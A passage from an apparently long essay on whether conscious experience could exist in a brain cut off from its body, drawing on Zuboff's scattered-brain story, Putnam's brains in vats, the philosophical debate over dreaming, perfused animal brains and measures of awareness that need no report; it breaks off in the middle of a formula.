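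One night a drunken watchman's arm lands in the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Someone suggests running wires between the cut ends so that impulses can still cross. They have already decided that a body is unnecessary, and a colleague called Cassander worries that they are now assuming the two halves don't have to be close together, when an experience might require that. The others ask how the hemispheres could "know" that wires connect them. They say that if they attached a mouth to the brain, the man would tell them what fun he was having.

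Then somebody points out that impulses take slightly longer to travel along the wires than across an undivided brain, which would spoil the pattern. Radio signals would also take time. So the scientists plan to fit each half with a programmed cartridge that delivers, at the right moments, the impulses that half would have received from the other. This would fix the timing, but neither half would affect the other. Cassander objects that they have given up causal connection, and they answer him as before.

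Once the halves work separately, there seems to be no reason to run them at the same time. One laboratory can play its half of an experience today, and a second laboratory can play the other half on a different day. The halves also don't have to face each other as they did in the skull.

Ten centuries later, people have divided the brain into single neurons. Billions of people across the galaxy each look after one neuron in its own bath, with a cartridge that fires it on schedule. They again insist that the neurons fire in the right order, but have never explained why order should matter between neurons when it didn't between hemispheres.

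An operator named Spoilar ends the project. He has just replaced a worn-out neuron with another of the same type, as everyone does, when a neighbour whose bath has broken asks to share his. Spoilar realises that if neurons of one type are interchangeable and their positions don't matter, a single neuron could do the work of all the others of its type by firing repeatedly. If order doesn't matter either, it only needs to fire once. One firing of each type of neuron would then be enough for every possible experience, and those firings already occur in anyone's head.

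Insisting on the right order wouldn't have saved the project. A second operator, also named Spoilar, notices that the heads of the people around him contain billions of neurons, with perhaps millions of each type firing at any moment, so the firings an experience needs at a given time are already happening somewhere in those heads. If the pattern doesn't have to be connected, the baths and cartridges are unnecessary. Critics of computational theories later reached a similar conclusion, arguing that one can interpret any object as running any program.

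The conclusion is absurd because it implies that every possible experience is happening all the time, and because it undermines itself. People believe in neurons because of experiences such as looking through a microscope. If unconnected firings scattered among other people's heads could produce those experiences, having them would not be evidence that microscopes or neurons ever existed. Spoilar concludes that Cassander must have been at least partly right.

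### Where to stop

The scientists' two standard answers to Cassander are bad. No single neuron can detect the experience it contributes to, so asking what a neuron could detect won't reveal which relations between neurons matter. Similarly, a letter's position among other letters affects which word they spell, even though the letter itself contains no information about the word.

Once the cartridges are in place, what the mouth says is no better as evidence, as Gidon and colleagues show in a modern version of Zuboff's story. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a device records every neuron in her brain. Electrodes then force each neuron to repeat its recorded activity, overriding any signals from other neurons. She presses the button again, but she would now do so whether or not she saw green, because the electrodes are driving the neurons that move her finger.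 Next, the experimenters block all the connections between her neurons. Finally, they cut out her visual cortex and play the recording into the separated pieces. Every neuron fires exactly as before, so anyone who thinks this firing is enough for experience has to say that she still sees green, and would see it even if her neurons were scattered around the world.

The best reply is that an experience requires the neurons to affect one another. On this view, the scientists went wrong when they replaced the wires with programmed cartridges. The wires let activity in one half of the brain cause activity in the other, so distance alone need not end an experience. Once the cartridges replace them, each half receives preprogrammed signals and neither affects the other. Similarly, an editor can combine recordings of two actors, each reading one side of a telephone call in a separate room, so that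 they sound like a conversation even though the actors never spoke to each other.

Gidon and colleagues raise a difficulty for this reply. If surgeons recorded the activity of a heart's cells and played it back into the same cells, the heart would pump blood, even though its cells no longer triggered one another. Why should the brain be different? One answer is that pumping depends only on how the muscle moves, whereas experience may depend on how the activity comes about. But that difference needs an argument, since merely asserting it would be a convenient way to avoid Zuboff's conclusion. The comparison gives only limited support to the claim that a scattered brain would have experience, because a heart whose cells lay in separate baths would pump nothing.

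Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, who edited the anthology that first printed Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, replied in the "Reflections" they added after it. They compared his reasoning to an argument that nobody needs books because a printer could print the alphabet once. They also asked where the cartridges' programs would come from. They likened inventing years of realistic signals from scratch to replacing television with made-up programmes on ten channels, and they thought that only the real world contains enough information to produce such signals.

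The alphabet comparison illustrates that arrangement matters, but it doesn't show which kind of arrangement experience needs. A page is meaningful only to someone who can read it, so the comparison could suggest that a brain needs an interpreter too. The reply about causes avoids this problem, because neurons affect one another whether or not anyone reads them. The objection about where the cartridges' contents come from has little force against a replayed dream, because the scientists could record the brain one night and play the recording back on another, without having to invent a world.

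For *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), the same researchers simulated a brain with five neurons and two inputs, and found that "the neurons must affect one another" can mean two things. Green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switched on at most one input and made only one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green, then attached a device that compared each neuron's voltage with the recording at every moment and injected current only if the two differed.

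When they showed the brain green light again, the device injected nothing, and the neurons made one another fire just as they had the first time. But the device would have forced the green response to red light too, so the network could no longer respond differently to different colours. If experience depends only on what the neurons actually do to one another, the device does not affect it. If experience also depends on what they would have done under other conditions, a device that never acts could change or end it, just as attaching the idle Klara could give Olympia an experience.

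Anyone who uses the causal reply against Zuboff can leave that choice open, because his cartridges remove both kinds of dependence. The dreaming brain in the tank keeps both, since its neurons still drive one another and would respond differently if disturbed. A person can therefore deny that the scattered brain has experience and accept that the dreaming brain does.

But Cassander's worry also applies to the first bath. If the relations between neurons matter, perhaps the relations between brain and body do too. Thompson and Cosmelli stressed that the brainstem and the body it regulates continually affect each other. Someone who puts the limit at the edge of the brain needs a reason why the causal connections within the brain are essential to experience and those between brain and body are not. Neither Zuboff's story nor the replies to it provide one.

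### What a brain in a vat can talk about

Hilary Putnam, who had answered Malcolm about dreams, published the best-known argument about brains in vats in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. He imagined that all sentient beings are, and always have been, brains in a vat. Automatic machinery, which exists by chance and not because a scientist built it, looks after them and sends them signals, so they all seem to live in one ordinary world. Putnam argued that if we were these brains, we couldn't truly say or think that we were.

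Putnam started from the idea that a word refers to something only if the speaker's use of it has the right kind of causal connection to that thing. If an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill, it hasn't drawn a picture of Churchill, since it knows nothing of him. Similarly, when the brains in Putnam's story use the word "vat", their use has no suitable connection to the real vat around them. It depends on signals from the machine, so their word refers to the vats in their shared illusion, or perhaps to whatever in the machine's program produces those vats.

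When one of these brains thinks "I am a brain in a vat," the sentence means, in the brain's language, that it is in one of the vats in the illusion. That is false, because in the illusion it has a body and walks around. If somebody who is not a brain in a vat thinks the same sentence, it is false in its ordinary meaning. Putnam concluded that the sentence is false whoever thinks it.

In *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Ludwig (1992) describes a common response, that this success would require giving up too much. If what my words mean depends on causes I can't check, then I no longer know what I am saying when I deny being a brain in a vat. Ludwig denies that a causal theory of reference has this consequence, though he also criticises how Putnam argues for the theory.

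Neither side disputes that the brains have experiences. Putnam assumes that things seem to them just as they seem to us, and asks what their thoughts are about. A brain that has only ever received a machine's signals might have an experience just like seeing a tree and still be unable to think about real trees. One could object that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, so a difference in reference would also change the experience. But this objection requires a further theory, and even if that theory were true, the brain would still have experiences, though different ones.

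The argument also depends on the brains having always been in the vat. But the woman in the tank learned the word "town" by living in towns. If she dreams of walking through one, her thoughts can be about real towns, at least as long as her words keep the meanings they had before the operation.

### Where an experience is

"Where is her dream?" could mean "Where is the process that produces it?" For Dennett's narrator, that process is in Houston, where his brain is, and when Hubert takes over there may be a second process in a computer nearby. For the woman, the process is in the tank, unless her missing body had been part of it. For a simulated person, it is in the sealed building.

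Someone might instead be asking where the subject feels she is. The woman feels she is in a town, which need not exist. Dennett's narrator feels he is under Tulsa while his brain is in Texas, and he doesn't seem to move when control switches from his brain to Hubert. So the fact that an experience doesn't feel like being in a tank doesn't show that it isn't happening in one.

It is harder to say whether the experience itself has a place. Dennett's narrator wonders whether his thought occurs in the vat, between his ears or nowhere, but remarks that he has no such trouble saying when it occurs. An experience that consists of neural activity is wherever that activity is, but if the activity only causes the experience, as some of Zuboff's scientists believed, the experience's location is harder to infer.

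Zuboff (1990) later argued, in *One Self*, that an experience has no single place of its own. He imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other, both receiving the same stimulation. A scientist instantly exchanges one quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, and you seem to stay where you are. The scientist then exchanges the remaining quarters one by one, and each time you again seem to stay. But now all the material of your brain is at the other end of the table, just as if the scientist had swapped the two brains whole, and in that case you would have moved. Zuboff thought that whether the brains were swapped whole or in quarters couldn't determine where you are. He concluded that there had been one subject and one experience all along, present in both brains, as *Huckleberry Finn* is one novel however many copies are in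 the shop.

Ordinary objects give a reason to doubt this. If two identical ships exchange all their planks one at a time, most people would say that each ship has stayed at its berth, but that towing each ship to the other's berth would make them change places. The planks end up in the same positions either way, so a ship's location does seem to depend on its history. Zuboff answers that a table or a brain can be partly in one place and partly in another, but a subject can't. That is plausible from the subject's own point of view, but someone who thinks a subject is a living brain will not accept it.

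If Zuboff is right, the woman's dream could continue after her pump failed, as long as a brain somewhere else, even billions of years later, went through the activity hers would have gone through next. But he doesn't think experiences can exist without any physical process. Her dream needs at least one brain, or something else capable of having it, just as a novel needs at least one copy.

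## Whether dreams show that experience needs no body: the debate since 2000

Zuboff's scientists assumed that experience stops at the edge of the brain, but nobody in his story gave a reason for this. Dreaming might provide one, because a sleeper has vivid experiences even though her brain has lost most of its contact with her limbs and surroundings. Malcolm denied that dreams are experiences and Dennett doubted it, but most philosophers in the recent debate accept that they are. They disagree about whether dreams show that a brain could have experiences without a body.

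### Revonsuo's argument

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë published a theory that seeing is something people do, not a picture that forms in the brain. Someone looking at a bottle has practical knowledge of how its image will shift on her retina if she moves her eyes. According to the theory, she sees the bottle by using this knowledge as she explores. Her brain doesn't need a detailed copy of the room, because she can look again at any part of the room itself. The whole room seems present to her because she sees each part whenever she looks at it, just as a refrigerator light seems always to be on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door.

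A dreamer has no room to look at. Antti Revonsuo (2002), in *Dreaming and the place of consciousness in nature*, used this fact against O'Regan and Noë. His argument has three steps:

1. People in REM sleep have full experiences. A dreamer usually finds herself with a body, in the middle of a world that she can see, hear and move around in, as in waking life.
2. During REM sleep, very few sensory signals affect what she experiences, and her muscles are almost completely limp. Her brain is about as active as when she is awake.
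3. Therefore, the immediate conditions that suffice for the full range of conscious experience are inside the brain.

Revonsuo also pointed to people who have gone blind but occasionally have fully visual dreams, in which they can see colours or the face of someone they love. They can't be exploring a visible world with their eyes, so visual experience can't require such exploration.

The word "immediate" is important in the conclusion because the body still sustains a dreamer's brain while it is cut off from the senses. The heart pumps blood to the brain, the lungs supply its oxygen and the glands adjust its chemistry. Revonsuo goes on to write that realistic experiences of being in a world require nothing more than a brain in REM sleep. Dreams alone don't establish this. He also needs the premise that whatever the body does for the brain during REM sleep only supports the experience and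 is not part of it.

He returned to the subject in *Hard to See the Problem?* (2015), where he concluded that externalist, embodied and enactive theories cannot explain consciousness. Enactive theories, such as Noë's, treat experience as something a creature does with its body. Conscious Entities' *Hard Problem not Easy* (2015) might supply the missing premise. A person's physical situation may be the same in dreaming as in unconscious sleep, except for what the brain is doing. If experience comes and goes while the body stays the same, it seems to belong to the brain.

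But this argument shows only what makes the difference between having an experience and having none, which may not be all that experience requires. The position of a switch may be the only difference between a lamp that is on and one that is off, but the lamp also needs a bulb to give light.

### Whether dreaming is like seeing

In their first reply to Revonsuo, O'Regan and Noë said that visual experience requires knowledge of how movement changes sensation, not actual movement. A dreamer still has that knowledge, and they allowed that it is, in some sense, in her brain. They therefore conceded that brain activity during dreaming is enough to produce the dream. The woman in the tank learned how to look around long before her operation, so this reply doesn't imply that her dream would stop.

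Ned Block thought the theory had lost its original point. In a published exchange with O'Regan, he complained that its supporters describe seeing as an activity but, when someone mentions dreams, say that being poised to move is enough. He added that it isn't clear that a dreamer is poised to move in the way a waking perceiver is. The woman in the tank has no eyes or neck, so she could be poised only in the sense that her brain might prepare the commands to move them.

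Noë later argued that dreams are the wrong kind of experience to support Revonsuo's conclusion. According to Conscious Entities, he claimed that dreams are less rich and stable than waking experience, that seeing in a dream is not real seeing, and that all dream experiences depend on earlier real ones.

O'Regan and Noë had already cited Stephen LaBerge, who told them that the writing on a dreamt sign is different each time the dreamer looks. Their theory predicts this, because there is no actual sign to keep the words the same. Revonsuo answered that Noë had far too little evidence that dreams in general are like this. *Dreaming of a stable world* supports Revonsuo, arguing that the dream world appears mostly stable and that sleepers' eyes seem to follow what they look at in the dream.

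Unstable dreams wouldn't settle the matter anyway. Researchers who scanned people in REM sleep found reduced activity in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. If the writing on a sign changes during a dream, the cause may be how the sleeping brain works rather than the lack of a real sign.

The claim that dream seeing isn't real seeing is true in one sense, because someone dreaming of a town has no town in front of her to see. But Revonsuo objected that Noë simply assumes that an experience without an outside object isn't a real experience. The woman in the tank may have an experience of walking through a town without seeing one.

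A defender of Noë can argue for a subtler difference between dreaming and seeing. When someone looks at a pencil, she experiences it as having a far side that she could turn towards her. A dreamt pencil has no far side unless she dreams of turning it, so perhaps even a dream of a simple shape lacks something that seeing the shape has. But a dreamt pencil may also seem to have a far side, and whether it really has one might not affect how it seems to her before she turns it.

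Conscious Entities suggests that dreaming of a sheep may be a little like watching a film about seeing one. It concludes that Revonsuo's argument is decisive only if the brain state of dreaming that one sees a sheep could be identical to that of really seeing one. That condition would matter for showing that waking perception lies wholly in the brain, but it isn't needed to show that a brain by itself can have some experience. Even if dreams differ in kind from perception, the woman's dream might continue in the tank.

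Revonsuo replied to Noë's claim about earlier experiences by arguing that a dream which reuses old experiences is still an experience happening now. He also argued that dreams do more than reuse old experiences, because people who have been paraplegic since birth dream of walking. The claim also fits poorly with Noë's own theory. If seeing a bottle consists in exploring the bottle in front of you, it's hard to understand how having explored other bottles years ago could substitute for that.

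### Whether the tank would become a body

In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson (2010) asked what a tank would need to do before a brain inside it could have any experience. Without arguing from dreams, they concluded that the tank would have to do most of what a body does. They illustrated this with the brain's sugar supply.

The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses 20 percent of the energy the body produces with oxygen. When neurons become active, nearby support cells take up more glucose from the blood. The brain can also raise blood glucose by prompting the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenaline, while the pancreas releases less insulin and muscle and fat take up less glucose. Cortisol then reaches receptors in the brain and adjusts the system that caused its release.

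So the brain and its supply regulate each other, and the same goes for salts, water and other substances. Cosmelli and Thompson also describe proposals by the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, who trace the basic feeling of being a self to how the brain monitors and regulates the body. If these proposals are right, a tank that supports experience has to give the brain something like a body to regulate.

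Cosmelli and Thompson add that to reproduce waking perception, the vat would also need senses and movable parts under the brain's control. They propose, as a default assumption, that any working vat would be a "surrogate body", able to regulate itself and to sense and act on the outside world. Anyone who thinks something simpler could work would then have to make the case for it.

Cosmelli and Thompson also argue that the body may partly constitute experience. Philosophers call everything that suffices for a state its total realizer, and the part that distinguishes one conscious state from another its core realizer. Block and others expect the core realizer to consist of neurons. Testing this would require switching experience on and off by changing only neurons. Cosmelli and Thompson think this can't be done, because every change in neural activity also changes the chemistry around the neurons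 and sets off adjustments elsewhere. They would therefore reject the idea that the sleeping body stays the same while experience comes and goes.

However, close two-way dependence doesn't show that two things form a single thing. In a heated aquarium, the thermostat and the water's temperature control each other, but the temperature belongs to the water alone. An internalist can say that experience likewise belongs to the neurons alone, however closely they and the body regulate each other.

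Cosmelli and Thompson could answer that we know what temperature is, and so know where to look for it, but have no comparable account of experience. They say that nobody yet has a clear way to distinguish what constitutes consciousness from what merely causes it. This is a fair criticism of internalists who assume without argument that the body is only life support. It also weakens Cosmelli and Thompson's own case, since without a way to draw that distinction they can't show that the body is more than life support.

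The philosopher Andy Clark has tried to give a reason for limiting conscious experience to the brain. He is best known for arguing that notebooks and other tools can be part of a person's mind, but he makes an exception for experience. In a passage that Kirchhoff quotes, Clark wrote that the machinery of experience "can still quite reasonably be thought to be wholly internal". His reason, which Hanna discusses in *Minding the Body*, is that neurons can exchange signals faster than the rest of the body can follow. The body filters out the fast signals, much as a wall blocks the treble of a neighbour's music but lets the bass through. If experience depends on fast patterns of activity, only the brain can contain them.

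That condition is open to serious doubt, because hormones act slowly but could still be part of an experience, especially a lasting mood. Clark's reason works best against theories that place experience in quick loops running through the eyes, muscles and surroundings. It is weaker against the idea that experience partly consists in regulating a living body.

Hanna defends a view of this second kind, that the conscious mind extends throughout the living body but not beyond it. Revonsuo's argument does not refute this view, because a sleeper who ignores the world still has a living body.

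Dreams do make it harder to defend Cosmelli and Thompson's requirement that the whole system be able to sense and act. A REM sleeper hardly does either for minutes at a time. She keeps the ability, since she could wake up, but it's hard to see why an ability she isn't using should determine whether she dreams or experiences nothing. The same difficulty arises with the spare Klara, which might turn a recording into an experience without ever doing anything.

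If we drop that requirement for dreams and keep the one about regulation, the disagreement over the tank becomes smaller. Cosmelli and Thompson accept that if the tank and brain regulated each other in the right way, there would be reason to think some kind of subjective experience was occurring. They would attribute it to the brain and tank together, while Block would attribute it to the brain, which the tank kept working.

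### How a sleeping body gets into a dream

The philosopher Jennifer Windt thinks Revonsuo's second step exaggerates a sleeper's isolation. In *Predictive brains, dreaming selves, sleeping bodies* (2018), she rejects what she calls "cranial envatment", the view that dreaming is a natural case of being a brain in a vat. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) nevertheless groups her with Revonsuo and Thomas Metzinger as defenders of the idea that dreaming is a realistic simulation of a world, constructed inside the brain.

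Windt separates two ways a dream can involve a body. The dreamer may experience having one, and the dream may depend on signals from the sleeping body or cause movements in it. She thinks dreams involve the body weakly in both ways, and that the degree varies between dreams and between stages of sleep. Her view revives part of a nineteenth-century theory that dreams are distorted perceptions of the sleeper's own body. She thinks researchers should look to the sleeping body as well as to the brain, though she doesn't think all dreams come from bodily sensations.

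Experiments support her, though mainly for touch and pressure. The pressure cuffs that led sleepers to dream of strange shoes also led some to dream of trouble moving. Windt writes in *Minimal selves, dreaming minds, and sleeping bodies*, on The Brains Blog, that such stimulation seems to enter dreams more often than lights or sounds do.

Vision is at the other extreme. In 1965 Allan Rechtschaffen and David Foulkes taped sleepers' eyes open and showed them lit objects, such as books and coffee pots, during REM sleep. Independent judges who tried to match the objects to the dream reports did no better than chance, and none of the objects clearly appeared in a dream. So very little of what people see in dreams seems to come through their eyes at the time.

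The brain's isolation also varies within REM sleep, which alternates between bursts of eye movements and quieter periods. In 2007 Wehrle and colleagues played sounds to sleepers in a brain scanner. The sleepers' auditory cortex still responded a little during the quieter periods. During the bursts, a network connecting the cortex with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensory signals, seemed to work as a closed loop.

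One study found that people woken during these bursts described clearer and more vivid images, and another found no difference. Windt mentions these results to show how much isolation varies, but they also support Revonsuo. If dreams relied on signals from outside, we would expect them to fade when the brain is most closed off, and they don't seem to.

Breathing may explain a frightening experience that people in many cultures have described. Someone seems to wake, can't move, and finds an old hag or a demon sitting on her chest and choking her. Windt points out that REM sleep brings both limp muscles and rapid, shallow breathing. If these continue as a person wakes, she may feel them as paralysis and pressure, and may imagine an attacker because she is afraid. The explanation is persuasive, but most of these episodes occur on the border between sleep and waking, when the body probably influences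 experience more than it does in the middle of a dream.

The evidence about balance is weaker. People often dream of flying, floating or falling, and The Brains Blog suggests that such dreams reflect the brain's loss of contact with the body lying in bed. That is plausible, since people normally use their sense of balance to tell which way is down. But people may also dream of falling because they fear it, and the frequency of these dreams can't show which explanation is right.

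Windt's most ambitious proposal concerns muscle twitches. Sleepers twitch during REM sleep despite the general loss of muscle tone, and scientists once dismissed the twitches as by-products of dreaming. The neuroscientist Mark Blumberg thinks they help the brain learn about its body. He compares the brain to a prisoner in the control room of a giant robot, surrounded by unlabelled buttons and lights. She would learn little by pressing all the buttons at once, but if she pressed a few at a time and watched the lights, she could work out what each button moved.

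Studies of development support this idea. Cosmelli and Thompson cite experiments in which feedback from twitches during sleep was critical for matching the spinal cord's reflex circuits to the shape of the body. Such feedback also helps organise the brain's map of the body's surface. Windt suggests that the feeling of moving in a dream is connected with this process, in which the brain samples its own body. This remains a hypothesis for adults, and much dreamt movement occurs without any matching visible movement, as when someone dreams of flying while lying still.

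None of these findings shows that the body partly constitutes a dream. The sound of an alarm clock can enter a dream too, but hardly anyone would say that the clock partly constitutes the dream. Windt says that she is describing what causes and enables dreams, and that she makes no strong claim about what constitutes them. So her account corrects Revonsuo's description of sleep but does not refute his conclusion.

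### Dreams that don't match the dreamer's body

In other dreams, the dreamt body differs so much from the sleeper's actual body that the brain itself must supply much of it. The clearest example is the walking dreams of people paraplegic since birth. Their legs have never sent their brains the sensations of walking, so these dreams can't be replays of their own steps.

These dreams don't show that a brain needs no bodily past. People born paraplegic have watched others walk, and most have moved their arms and felt themselves carried or wheeled from place to place. They also can't compare walking in a dream with walking while awake. Their reports of walking in dreams therefore show that the dreams included legs and movement, but not that they felt the way walking feels to someone who does it every day.

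People who have lost a limb provide a more detailed comparison because they remember having it. Some feel tingling or pain in the missing limb while awake. The Brains Blog describes dreams in which these people have the limb back and can see and move it but don't feel it, and the pain is gone. Dreamers in general often report moving but seldom report touch, pain, pressure or sensations from their internal organs.

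Windt suggests that the brain doesn't produce these sensations when it has little contact with the body. If so, the woman in the tank might see herself walking through the town without feeling the pavement under her feet. Her nightmares might also change. Dennett's narrator still felt a sinking in his bowels after he lost contact with his body, but in an ordinary nightmare the dreamer's heart may really be racing, and her brain may register it. Researchers know little about how signals from the heart and other organs affect dreams, so nobody can say how much of that fear would remain in a tank.

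A few people report dreams in which they had no body and were only a point from which they saw things. Windt thinks that a sense of being somewhere, at some moment, is enough for a dream to have a self in it. She treats bodiless dreams as an extreme effect of the brain's separation from the body during REM sleep. But these people had living bodies while they dreamed, so their reports don't show that a dream can happen without one.

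### What a removed brain loses

People who ask whether dreams depend on a body may have in mind the body that shaped the brain, the body that appears in the dream, the signals that reach the brain during sleep, or the chemical regulation that keeps the brain working. An operation would affect each differently.

Removing the woman's brain would not take away her bodily past. Her brain developed in a body, and development leaves lasting effects. Researchers who let infant ferrets hear through simulated adult ears found that the normal changes in how the young auditory cortex codes the location of sounds seemed to come entirely from the growth of the ears. Only a brain grown in a tank from the start would lack such a history, and the dreams of people who grew up with bodies are poor evidence about what that brain would experience. Cosmelli and Thompson mention the developmental evidence, but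 they don't dispute the usual view that a brain's history is irrelevant to whether it is conscious now.

The dreamed body would also survive, at least at first. It consists of the dreamer's experience of having legs, hands and a position. Amputees dream that they have their missing limbs, and people born paraplegic dream of making movements that they can't make when awake. The dreamed body might change over time if the brain needs occasional sensations to keep its model of the body accurate. Bodiless dreams suggest that experience could continue even if this model disappeared.

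A dreamer whose brain was moved from her body to a tank would lose all sensory input, including the faint signals that reach a sleeper's brain from her skin, her lungs and the balance organs in her ears. But the thought experiment stipulates that her brain does exactly what it would have done in bed. If a leg cramp would have changed her dream in bed, the dream in the tank can match it only if a machine sends the cramp's signals to the cut nerve. Without such a machine, the stipulation holds only for a stretch of sleep in which no signal from her body would have made a difference. Evidence from REM sleep suggests that dreaming could continue without these signals, though with different contents. It doesn't prove this, because researchers have observed only sleepers with some sensory input, however low.

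Dreams tell us least about how the brain depends on the body for chemical regulation. The surgeons would remove her heart, liver and glands, and the tank would have to do their work. These organs keep supporting the brain during sleep, so studies of ordinary sleepers can't determine whether a replacement would only keep her brain dreaming or would become part of what has the dream.

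## Brains and hemispheres cut off from the body, from the 1960s to 2026

Since the 1960s, several laboratories have built equipment that does part of what the woman's tank would have to do, but for animal brains. Surgeons treating epilepsy have also cut almost all the nerve connections between half of a living patient's brain and the rest of the brain and body, while keeping its blood supply intact. Neither a removed brain nor a disconnected half can report an experience, so researchers have to judge from its physical activity whether it might be having one.

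### Whole brains on a pump

In the early 1960s, the neurosurgeon Robert White and his colleagues in Cleveland, Ohio, isolated the brains of rhesus monkeys from their bodies and supplied them with blood from other monkeys. The brains remained electrically active for hours, relying on the other monkeys' hearts, lungs and livers.

By 1993, researchers could keep a guinea pig's brain working in the laboratory by pumping fluid through it at low temperature, without using drugs to suppress its neurons. According to Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), signals still passed through chains of several neurons, and stimulation could change the strength of connections between neurons. The three think these results raise the possibility of awareness in a "naked brain" but give no direct evidence of it.

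Large brains are harder to keep alive, and doctors have generally believed that these brains tolerate only a few minutes without blood. Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, tested this belief on the brains of pigs killed for food. Four hours after death, they connected the brains' arteries to a system called BrainEx, whose pump imitates a heartbeat. For six hours, the system circulated a fluid at 37°C that contained haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, but no blood cells.

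Brains that received a control fluid swelled, and by the end of the six hours nothing was flowing through them. In the BrainEx brains, the fluid reached the smallest blood vessels, fewer cells died, and the tissue remained metabolically active. Their arteries carried more fluid after the team gave a drug that widens them. Some neurons showed spontaneous activity at their synapses, though *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (2025) points out that this finding comes from a small number of neurons in vitro.

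The team never recorded organised electrical activity across a whole brain. Vrselja told Medical News Today that, by clinical definition, it was "not a living brain". Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the researchers were ready to stop such activity with anaesthetics and cooling if it appeared. But the fluid already contained substances that inhibit neurons, and Bayne and colleagues point out that these might explain the lack of activity. Perhaps these brains could have become active in a different fluid, or perhaps four hours without blood had damaged them too badly.

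A later experiment gives some reason to suspect damage. In *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* (2024), Guo, Yin and colleagues describe how they killed anaesthetised minipigs, cut off their heads and pumped a fluid based on whole blood through the heads at 37°C. Within half an hour, electrodes on the scalp picked up alpha and beta waves, fairly fast rhythms common in waking brains. In four of five heads, these waves disappeared after three to five hours. When the team added a working liver to the circuit, the waves lasted the full six hours in all five heads. The liver may have helped by producing ketone bodies, a fuel the brain can use when glucose is short.

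The team then tried longer periods without blood, always with a liver in the circuit. After 50 minutes, the waves came back in all five brains and lasted to the end. After an hour, they came back but faded within three or four hours. After four hours without blood, they never returned. The fluid can't have silenced those last brains, because the others were active in it. The BrainEx brains had also gone four hours without blood, so they might have stayed silent even without the inhibitors. But the two teams used different fluids and procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

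Guo and colleagues write that alpha and beta waves are considered to represent conscious activity, and *The Applications and Future Prospects of Organ Medicine*, a review, says brain-liver perfusion "restored signs of consciousness". That claim is too strong, because waves at these frequencies can also appear in coma and under anaesthesia. Guo and colleagues themselves call for a fuller assessment of brain function. The heads still had eyes and ears, so they were less isolated than the brain in the tank.

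The liver result is relevant to Cosmelli and Thompson's argument that a working tank would have to do most of what a body does, because adding one organ made brain activity last when it otherwise faded. But we would expect the same result if the liver only kept the neurons healthy, so it doesn't show that a liver is part of any experience.

In 2023, a team in Dallas, Texas, left an anaesthetised pig's brain in its head and used a computer-controlled pump to supply the brain with blood separately from the rest of the body. The brain's electrical activity changed little over about five hours. Because the brain stayed in place, the experiment tested the pump more than the effects of isolation.

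The company Bexorg now uses BrainEx technology to perfuse human brains too, so that drug developers can test treatments on them. Futurism's *Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that the company slices each brain into hundreds of pieces after 24 hours and plans to process up to 1,600 a year. Another company, Biohaven, has already used 130. Bexorg had published no paper on its human brains when the article appeared, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what activity they show. Longer survival is at least plausible, because a year before the BrainEx paper, its senior author, Nenad Sestan, described pig brains that had lasted up to 36 hours in what Offord, in *Researchers Succeed in Keeping Disembodied Pig Brains Alive*, calls a comatose-like state.

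### Conscious people whose nerves have failed

Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare illness, comes closer than any of these experiments to showing what happens to experience when a brain loses contact with the body. The immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Bayne and colleagues describe extreme cases in which patients can't move at all, even their eyes, and lose most of their sensation. A doctor could mistake them for brain-dead. Yet scans show no change in the brain, and the few available electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity from the scalp, show normal waking patterns or mild slowing.

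In some of these patients, brain activity responds to spoken commands. People who recover are often confused and remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious, in an altered state, while completely paralysed. Many also have intense hallucinations early in the illness, and some of these hallucinations resemble the ones people have in sensory deprivation tanks.

These patients are better evidence about cut nerves than dreamers are, because their nerves have failed, whereas a sleeper's nerves still work and her brain mostly ignores them. But the patients keep some sensation, and their hearts, livers and glands still regulate the blood that reaches their brains. The pig heads had lost those organs but kept their eyes and ears. Nobody has yet lost both the nerves and the organs and later described the experience.

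The illness also suggests that duration may matter. As total paralysis continues, the sleep-wake cycle breaks down and the EEG becomes harder to interpret. Bayne and colleagues allow that an isolated brain might be conscious briefly but need outside signals to stay conscious for longer.

### Measures that need no report

An island of awareness, as Bayne and colleagues use the term, has no connection through which it could report its experience, unlike patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome, who can recover and describe what happened to them. The researchers count removed brains, disconnected hemispheres and lab-grown brain tissue as possible cases, and suggest looking for consciousness by studying how the parts of such a system affect one another.

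Their main example is the perturbational complexity index. A researcher holds a magnetic coil against the head and delivers a brief pulse, which makes the neurons underneath fire. Electrodes record how the activity spreads. After many pulses, a computer writes the reliable part of the response as a grid, with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. It enters 1 where the pulse has caused activity and 0 elsewhere. In a tiny grid of three places and four moments, the response might take any of these forms:

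Local: 0110, 0000, 0000

Uniform: 0110, 0110, 0110

Varied: 0110, 0011, 1001

The computer then compresses the grid as it would a file. The local response compresses well because most of it is empty, and the uniform one because every row is the same. The varied response doesn't compress as well. A high score therefore requires activity that spreads through the cortex and differs from place to place. People who later report that they were dreaming or hallucinating under the anaesthetic ketamine get high scores. The test doesn't need working eyes or ears because the pulse acts directly on the cortex.

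The spectral exponent needs no pulse, only a recording of the brain's own activity. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, describe how to calculate it. Every EEG mixes slow and fast waves, and the slow ones are usually stronger. The researchers measure the power P at each frequency f, set aside any frequencies with unusual peaks, and fit a straight line:

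log P = a + b log f

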